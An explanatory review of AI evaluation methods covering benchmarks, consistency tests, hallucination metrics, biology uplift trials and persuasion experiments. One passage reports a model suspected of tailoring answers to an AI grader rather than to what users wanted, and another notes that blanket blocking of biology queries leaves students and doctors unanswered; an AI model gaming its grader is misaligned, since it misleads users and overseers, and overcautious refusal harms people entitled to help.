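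Many companies run safety classifiers, programs that watch for risky topics and can block an answer, and these can also lower scores. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) found in *GDPx*, a new test of professional tasks, that classifiers had lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology, which they think is probably because its classifiers are weaker. A model with a low biology score may therefore be able to answer many questions that its classifiers block, and anyone who removed the classifiers, or obtained the model without them, could get those answers.

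### Secret exams and shorter ones

Many test-makers now keep their questions secret. ARC Prize reports the scores of leading models only on unpublished tasks, and one of its sets is entirely private. Commercial models run on their makers' computers, so testing them on the private set would mean sending its tasks to those companies. ARC Prize tests them on a "semi-private" set instead, and has to trust the companies not to collect the tasks.

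Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check the questions. FrontierMath had been in use for more than a year and a half before Epoch corrected it. HLE's questions are public, which makes them easier to leak but also allowed FutureHouse to go through them and find the bad ones.

Artificial Analysis has replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half of which test reasoning and half knowledge. All of them require an open answer, which removes the marks that a model can pick up by guessing among options. The model takes the exam once, without tools, and another language model decides whether each answer matches the key. This is cheap, but the grader can make mistakes of its own. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*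 (2026). How big would a gap have to be to mean something? With $n$ questions and a true success rate $p$, the standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for 1,000 questions is at most 1.6 percentage points. A difference of one or two points between models could easily be chance. On GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, the standard error can reach 3.6 points.

HLE-Diamond is not private, so it does little to prevent contamination. Artificial Analysis relies on other parts of its index for that protection, and five of the nine tests are private. Six of the nine let the model use tools, for example to write and run programs. Exams in which a model only answers questions are becoming a smaller part of how the industry measures progress.

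### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems test a model on answers it can't have memorised, provided they really are unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a public list of which are open, meaning only that he doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. This was a useful search of the literature, but the model hadn't solved the problems itself.

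Announcements like this have another weakness even when the solution is new, because a company can run a model on hundreds of problems at great expense and publish only the few solutions that worked. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős instead gives models open Erdős problems under a fixed budget, so failures count too and a model can't raise its success rate by spending more. The problems are still a lopsided sample of mathematics, since Erdős liked problems in number theory and combinatorics that take only a few lines to state.

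Somebody also has to check the solutions, and their number is growing quickly. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, so outsiders can repeat the check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Outsiders can't confirm those results until specialists read them, and there aren't enough specialists to read hundreds of papers soon.

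The most famous result came a month later. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and that mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers $s$. According to the hypothesis, the function is zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with an internal version of Claude.

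He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code with about 175,000 files. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a Lean check confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but not that the theorem in the code is really the Riemann hypothesis or that the proof has no hidden assumptions. People have to check both.

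The organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement, and that separate checkers then went through the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes an announcement expressing "full confidence" in the proof. Anthropic first sold shares to the public that week, so it had an obvious interest in good news, and a mechanical check is valuable because it doesn't depend on trust in the company.

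The joint statement covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a generalised version for a larger family of functions, and that version needs its own certificate. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said he was "super excited" but noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a two-year wait, and its president noted that they predate AI.

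It is also hard to say how much of the achievement belongs to the model. By his own account, Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Unlike an exam score, the result does not show what the model can do alone. Nobody has published how many attempts at other approaches or problems failed.

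### Recall, narrow training or general ability

Sceptics about exam scores claim either that models recall answers they have seen, or that developers train them so heavily on exam-like tasks that high scores are weak evidence of any other ability. The second claim is harder to refute, because a model can work out the answer to a new question and still be good only at questions of that type.

Recall explains some successes, such as the ten Erdős problems, but it can't explain the strongest results, since no library contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra seemed to work things out as it played. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms, and wrote down rules as it discovered them. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on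 96% of the levels. This baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Such efficiency could also mean that the model had seen the games before. The notes that ARC Prize quotes can't rule this out because they come from public games, but the model's score of 99.9% on the semi-private games makes it unlikely.

The argument about narrow training fits more of the evidence. Developers have known what ARC-AGI-3 looks like since March 2026 and could have built thousands of practice games. Companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to know whether they did. If they did, a private test set would not help much, because it contains new games of a familiar kind. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most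 of the real world.

Mathematics might be narrow in a similar way. Developers can reward a model for every correct answer or valid proof, and a computer can do the marking millions of times, which is possible in hardly any other field. This argument predicts worse results where marking takes more work and success is harder to define, and the GDPx results seem to fit. When Kan and colleagues published GDPx in November 2026, the best model scored 12%, and nearly all models scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. But they chose tasks that current models mostly fail, and the same kind of selection made HLE look so hard in 2025. HLE's low scores didn't last, and a low score on a new exam of this kind doesn't show whether models lack a general ability or haven't been trained on such tasks yet.

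A fairer test would use tasks that nobody chose for their difficulty, in fields that developers had not trained for. Exams rarely meet both conditions. The evidence so far seems to show that models can solve very hard problems that are new to them, and it is strongest where a computer can check the answer. How far this ability carries over to other work is an open question. Even if it carries over poorly, it could still be dangerous, because a program can often check whether a hacking attempt has worked.

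### Whether a right answer helps anyone

In GPQA, people from outside a question's field got 34% right with a search engine and plenty of time. Copying a current model's answers would have raised their score to more than 90%, so a model could help people greatly with expert questions like these. But experts had already written the questions, supplied all the relevant facts and made sure that one of the four options was correct. An exam doesn't test whether someone with a sick relative or a failing business can work out what to ask, include the most important fact, recognise a good answer and act on it.

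Users' opinions of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much a model's scores and its usefulness can differ. thezvi writes that it solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what its user wanted. The media company Every tried it on its own coding, writing and design work, and none of its testers switched back to it. Other users, many with mathematical or scientific problems, were delighted, and one reported that it finished a project he had spent two months on with another model. These impressions come from people who chose to write about the model, with no control group. But they fit the exam results, since the satisfied users often had problems much like exam questions, with a clear goal and a way to check the answer.

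## Tests of consistency and of invented answers

Exams of expert questions measure the best a model can do, but anyone who relies on a model also needs to know how consistently it succeeds at tasks it can do. In 2025 researchers at Wharton, a business school, collected several answers to each GPQA Diamond question and warned that earlier benchmarks may have overestimated models' consistency. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy questions designed to test consistency. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling and hide its failures on elementary tasks.

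### Sixteen right answers

Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts, 316 with an image and 228 with text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). In one public example, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that aren't steaming. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Some of the text prompts require simple arithmetic, and others require the model to follow a formatting rule exactly.

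To find questions like these, Kelly and colleagues started with mistakes that users had posted on X and Reddit after new models came out. They sorted a trial set of 500 prompts into 23 narrow skills and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. Each question they kept has three variations, with different words, objects or layouts but the same logic. The final exam has 136 of these sets of four questions and covers 20 skills.

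Eighteen models took the exam. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code execution. A model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if four attempts at each prompt are all correct, for a total of 16 correct answers.

On single attempts, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Under the stricter rule, they passed 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the families, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%. All of the top five solved every family at least once, and in a sample of twelve stronger and weaker models, even the lowest-scoring model solved 98.5% of the families at least once. So on easy questions, weak models can do nearly everything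 that strong ones can, but far less reliably.

### Why the errors must cluster

When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the formulas for pass@k (at least one success in $k$ attempts) and pass^k (success in all of them) are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

Nobody can observe $p$ directly. Evaluators record $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and usually estimate both measures by considering every way to pick $k$ attempts out of the $n$:

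$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If a model gets five of six attempts right, its estimated pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the attempts include a success. Its estimated pass^4 is only 33%, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no wrong answer.

Now take a model that is right 97% of the time and needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. If all attempts were independent and equally hard, it would pass with probability

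$$0.97^{16} \approx 61\%.$$

Even at 98% per attempt, the figure would be 72%, well below the top five models' average of 85.8%. The gap arises because $p$ varies from family to family, which makes the average of $p^{16}$ higher than the 16th power of the average $p$. The difference is large if the errors are concentrated in a few families.

Astra's errors were heavily concentrated in a few families of tasks. It got 2.2% of single attempts wrong and failed 7.6% of the families, or about ten. If nearly all its errors fell in those ten families, it was wrong on about 29% of attempts there and almost never anywhere else. Someone who needs one of these ten kinds of task every day would then see regular failures from a model that is close to perfect on other work.

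### Pictures are harder than words

Most of the remaining failures involve visual perception, to which Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers. Rojas reports that the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. These shares are high partly because 58% of the prompts include an image. But even if every other error came from a text prompt, a prompt with an image was still about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer.

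Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols, probably because the chain of thought can only use what the model has already extracted from the image. A model can recheck a sum by writing out each step, but writing more won't recover a visual detail it missed, such as a wisp of steam. This exam doesn't let models run code, which they could use to enlarge part of the image and look again. The weakness is more serious for robots, which have to act on what their cameras record.

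Two years earlier, researchers could still easily make models fail with text alone. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a sentence that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer. They suspected that models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

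That study came out before nearly all of today's reasoning models. Only 3 of the 136 families in Humanity's First Exam test basic arithmetic, and Artificial Analysis has moved two much harder mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, to its list of legacy evaluations. Small variations still cause failures, but most of these failures now involve images. Kelly and colleagues also repeat every variation several times. From a single attempt, nobody can tell whether the new numbers caused a failure or the model sometimes fails on the old ones too.

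### Questions that some model had failed

The 85.8% figure doesn't describe easy questions in general. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues asked five models each candidate question four times per model, and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Easy questions could still pass this filter. One that all five models got right 97% of the time would have had a 46% chance of being kept. But the filter removed the questions that models almost never miss, and a typical user probably asks many of those.

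The choice of the five models may matter too. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a blind spot specific to Google's or Anthropic's models was more likely to get a question into the exam than one specific to OpenAI's. If newer models share their predecessors' blind spots, this gives OpenAI's models an advantage. OpenAI's models took the first two places on single attempts, although the effect could be too small to explain that.

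Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a distinction from traditional software engineering between testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability. Testers looking for faults should try whatever is most likely to break the system, but estimating how often it will fail requires a sample of the tasks that a particular user will give it. A clinic that wants to know how often a model will misread its forms, for example, has to test it on those forms. By this standard, Humanity's First Exam is much better for finding faults than for estimating reliability.

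At least three of four independent raters answered each original question correctly. Faisal puts the raters' average on a single attempt at 90.8%, below the top models' 96% to 98%. The raters' average can't be compared with the 85.8%, because the raters did not have to be right 16 times.

LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) points out that this is also not an independent evaluation. Google DeepMind wrote the questions, ran the models and graded its own products alongside its competitors'. It keeps 432 prompts private, so outsiders can inspect only 112. The results don't look like favouritism, since Google's flagship has the lowest family score of the top five.

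Models tend to get the four prompts in a family right or wrong together, so the exam is statistically closer to 136 questions than to 544. On that basis, Astra's score of 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Scores may soon need to include the exam's version number. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months, and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

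### How to measure invented answers

Asking a model the same question again exposes an error only if the second answer is different. If the model gives the same false date every time, a user who doesn't know the right one will see only consistent answers. This user needs a model that gives no answer rather than a false one, and the best-known test of this is AA-Omniscience, by Artificial Analysis.

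Version 1.1 has 3,000 private questions about facts. The model answers each one once, in its own words and without tools, and it can say that it doesn't know. Let $c$ be the share of questions it gets right, $w$ the share it gets wrong and $d$ the share it declines, leaving aside answers that are partly right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = c, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w+d}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\,(c-w).$$

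The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it fails to get right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that a high rate is a sign of overconfidence, not ignorance. In late 2025 the rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4, even though these models had broad knowledge.

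A year later the best results look very different. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, adds that Carbon's rate is the lowest of any model that gets at least 45% of the questions right. Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy of the models in that comparison, 68%. The remaining figures follow from the formulas, if Voss's second-hand number for Carbon is correct:

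| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of the answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 2% | 42% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

By this calculation, Carbon gives a false answer to only about 2% of factual questions, though Voss describes it as hallucinating 4.2% of the time. Its score of 54, on a scale from −100 to +100, is modest mostly because it declines so many questions, and when it does answer it is nearly always right. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) is also too pessimistic in taking that score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling facts.

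A low hallucination rate means little without the accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026 the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which is too small to store much knowledge. Artificial Analysis therefore counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model intelligence, and gives accuracy twice the weight. The newest models have taken the lead in accuracy. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on that measure.

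When should a model guess? If only correct answers count, it should always guess, because a wrong answer costs nothing. With the AA-Omniscience index, a guess that is right with probability $p$ changes the expected score in proportion to $p-(1-p)$, so guessing pays when $p$ is above one half. More generally, if a wrong answer does $L$ times as much damage as a right one does good, the model should answer only if

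$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For a lawyer who cites a case in court, $L$ might be 19 or more, so the model should be at least 95% sure. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 American court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year before. In one, the court penalised the lawyers more than $110,000 for citing 15 cases that did not exist and using eight false quotations. Some of the increase must come from wider use of the models and closer checking by courts, so it doesn't contradict the falling rates in the tests.

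AA-Omniscience has weaknesses of its own. According to Artificial Analysis, a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. If an answer in the key is wrong, the test penalizes a correct answer as an invented one. The test also bans tools, whereas most products can search the web. Scores from different versions of the test aren't strictly comparable. Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the index in Artificial Analysis' September results and 46 in the later ones.

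### Which number fits which risk

Pass@k is the right measure for someone who can retry and check the results. If a model succeeds on one attempt in five, 14 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A low consistency score therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack by someone who can see at once whether a break-in has worked.

Everything then depends on the checker. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example with GPT-4, a model from 2023, in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. After a round of corrections, 55 of its 100 plans were valid. Acting as its own judge, GPT-4 rejected only one of the valid plans but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Of the 92 plans that it approved, 54 were valid, or 59%, which is hardly better than the 55% before any checking. In general, if a checker wrongly accepts a share $a$ of bad answers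 and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of good ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)a}.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of retries. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make that answer more trustworthy, and could make it less so if the model is good at tailoring answers to the checker. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of this and writes that it is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

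An unsupervised agent needs consistency, but the right measure of it depends on the job. If a job chains 20 different tasks, each as hard for Astra as the average prompt in Humanity's First Exam, and nothing repairs an error, Astra completes the chain with probability $0.978^{20}$, or about 64%. Rojas warns that models that score 96% to 98% on single attempts can fail most tasks with many steps. On the same assumption, this happens from 17 steps at 96% and from 35 steps at 98%. The family score suits a job in which an agent repeats the same kind of task. Astra will then be right every time on most kinds of task and keep failing on a few. A firm can find those few in a trial and give them to a person, which it can't do with errors that might turn up anywhere.

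Consistency on clear questions is still not enough for most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even Astra, which came first in Humanity's First Exam. Every prompt in that exam has one correct answer and makes clear what the user wants, while a manager's request often leaves that unclear.

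For a user who trusts whatever the model writes, the most useful figure is the share of its answers that are false. On questions like those in AA-Omniscience, this user is much better off with Carbon than with Fable 5.1. A researcher who looks up every claim might prefer Fable 5.1, because it gives the right answer more often and checking will catch most of the false ones. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the user, as one would expect from Zhao's view of reliability.

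Zhao also distinguishes reliability from safety, since frequent errors can be harmless. Fewer errors can also increase the danger. If an attack takes 50 steps and mistakes can't be corrected, an agent that gets 97% of steps right completes it about 22% of the time, while one that gets 99.5% right completes it about 78% of the time. Making agents dependable enough to do a firm's accounts overnight also makes them more dependable for anyone who can get them to attack the firm.

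## Trials of what people do with a model's answers

A right answer helps only people who can act on it, and people may believe a wrong one. Researchers therefore run trials to find out what people do after reading an answer. They typically assign participants at random to work with or without a language model. The two groups should then be similar in talent and effort, so a large enough difference in their results is evidence that the model caused it.

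Exams can't replace trials of what people do with a model's answers. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), it was unclear at the time whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked there four hours a day for eight weeks. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet.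 The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools, e-mail and chat blocked.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks.

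Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with models either cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

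How many people with models would have had to finish for the trial to detect a benefit? Hong and colleagues used a test that calculates how often chance alone would put so many of the successes in one group. Suppose that five people finish without a model and 13 with one. The probability that at least 13 of these 18 people would land in the model group by chance is

$$\sum_{x=13}^{18} \frac{\binom{77}{x}\binom{76}{18-x}}{\binom{153}{18}} \approx 4\%,$$

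which is just below the usual limit of 5%. With 12 instead of 13 it is about 6%. The model group would thus have needed a success rate of 17%, more than two and a half times that of the other group.

The trial could easily have missed smaller benefits. If the models had doubled the odds of success, an average of nine or ten people in the group with models would have finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. They had planned for about 14 successes without models and 31 with them, but beginners found the work much harder than the researchers and outside forecasters had expected.

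The researchers later combined all five tasks in one analysis to get more out of the data. They estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit is again 2.62 by coincidence). They put the probability that models help at all at 85.5%. This analysis gives the trial's best estimate, but the researchers chose the method only after seeing how few people finished.

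The clearest sign of a benefit came from growing cells. With models, 53 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because a person who gets far in a task is counted at every step along the way.

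Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people who had models came to see them as less helpful, while people who had none became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Many biologists expected beginners to fail because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practised skill that written instructions leave out. The trial's results were mixed on this. Most beginners failed to complete the core tasks, but more than half of those working without a model learned to grow cells, which experts had thought would require a teacher at the bench.

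Some of the failures had a simpler cause, a plan that could not have worked. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reviews the model group's notebooks and chat records for one task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original study counted 56 of 60 people as having asked for the right materials, but many had also asked for wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people started the hands-on work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

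This raises the estimated success rate of the hands-on work from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). If the models had given everyone correct advice, and everyone had then done as well as those 29, about 25 of the 60 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who spotted the right plan may also have worked more carefully.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle clumsy questions better, and therefore expect future trials to show more uplift. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, also blamed the models, which he said would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The beginners believed wrong answers and lost days in the lab as a result.

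A model might help to pass on tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models analyzed experts' conversations and described what the experts were doing. Novices who received these explanations gave better replies, and the models' explanations improved replies more than the experts' own did. But the skill was choosing words, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written explanation would help a beginner with a manual skill.

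### Biology at a desk

Models help much more when the whole task is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, the beginners were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). With models, they also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

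The blog post *Novice Uplift?* criticises the headline figure of a fourfold improvement. It puts the change at about 5% to 17% correct, so people with a model were still wrong most of the time. The participants also knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried.

Both studies mostly used models of the same generation, so progress in AI can't explain why their estimates are so far apart. Hands-on work is a likely reason, but part of the gap comes from the different starting rates. If 55% of people succeed at growing cells without help, a model can raise that rate by a factor of at most 1.8, whereas a 5% rate of correct answers could rise by a factor of up to 20.

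Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat the beginners using them. On a 322-question virology test, according to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22% and beginners with models 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. Some of that gap is due to the newer models, but beginners evidently also fail to get many correct answers out of a model, or don't recognise them. A trial with beginners may therefore underestimate what a practised user could do with the same model.

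Other researchers ask people to write a complete plan of attack and have experts grade it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, did this for Amazon with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The participants had little or no training in the relevant field. One group used a search engine, another used a model, and a third wrote plans with the search engine and revised them with the model a day later. The graders didn't know which tools each participant had used.

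Graders rated the instructions in some of the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed a sizeable, statistically significant uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. Without the comparison groups, the expert-level instructions would have looked alarming in every field.

Trials with newer models are scarce and small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the AI developer Reflection ran in November 2026, before releasing its model Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The trial can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because it had few participants, one of whom was an extreme outlier, and it compared the two models with each other instead of with a search engine.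 The participants also did no laboratory work. Reflection is only beginning laboratory trials, and nobody seems to have published a finished one with a model from 2026.

Benchmarks offer some indirect evidence about these models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many older test tasks are no longer informative, and that recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks they think are relevant to real risks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* is closer to laboratory work, with 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, but it tests agents rather than the beginners who might rely on them.

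### CB-1 and CB-2

Developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone can run a long trial. They publish their reasons in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. Under the definitions it gave with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

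In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It had reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July and on Mythos 5 in June, though it called the Mythos 5 judgment much less clear than those for earlier models. Anthropic believed that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records a change in August to the threshold for new weapons, so Anthropic may not have applied exactly the same threshold in June and September.

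Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the tests for Claude Opus 4, which give an idea of what the company bases these judgments on. They included small trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and tests of virology and of ways around DNA suppliers' checks. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would help people trying to acquire such a weapon, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. On the newer question of CB-2, the outside group MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that this evidence depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

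The verdict that models have reached CB-1 is consistent with the laboratory trial. Anthropic could not exclude an uplift, and although Hong and colleagues did not detect one, their trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. CB-1 also refers to people with a basic technical background, who may get more out of a model than most of the trial's participants did.

Anthropic acted on its judgment by launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because harmful requests can look like legitimate research. The block can leave ordinary users, such as students or doctors, without an answer, so a judgment that is too cautious also does harm.

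### Out-arguing champions

Persuasion is easier to measure than laboratory skill. Researchers ask people for their opinion, let them have a conversation and ask again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

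In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with either a person or a model, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by giving information. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinion relative to the control group, and how many points further the models shifted it.

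| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | Lead of the models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters on the human side had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare, and the best of them could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the models' average.

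Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The models still led by 4.1 points. The debaters matched the models only when the researchers limited the models' replies to human speed and length, about 50 words after a minute and a half. Normally a model answered within a second and wrote almost 300 words.

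The longer replies contained more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation when the model ran at full speed and about 12 when it was slowed. In every group, more claims went with more persuasion, and false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt that the other side had made things up.

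Rating an opinion on a scale takes little commitment, so the fourth experiment involved money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Beforehand, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The gap of almost 15 pence is well established, but the ratio of about three to one is less reliable because the canvassers' figure is uncertain (1.5 to 11.6 pence).

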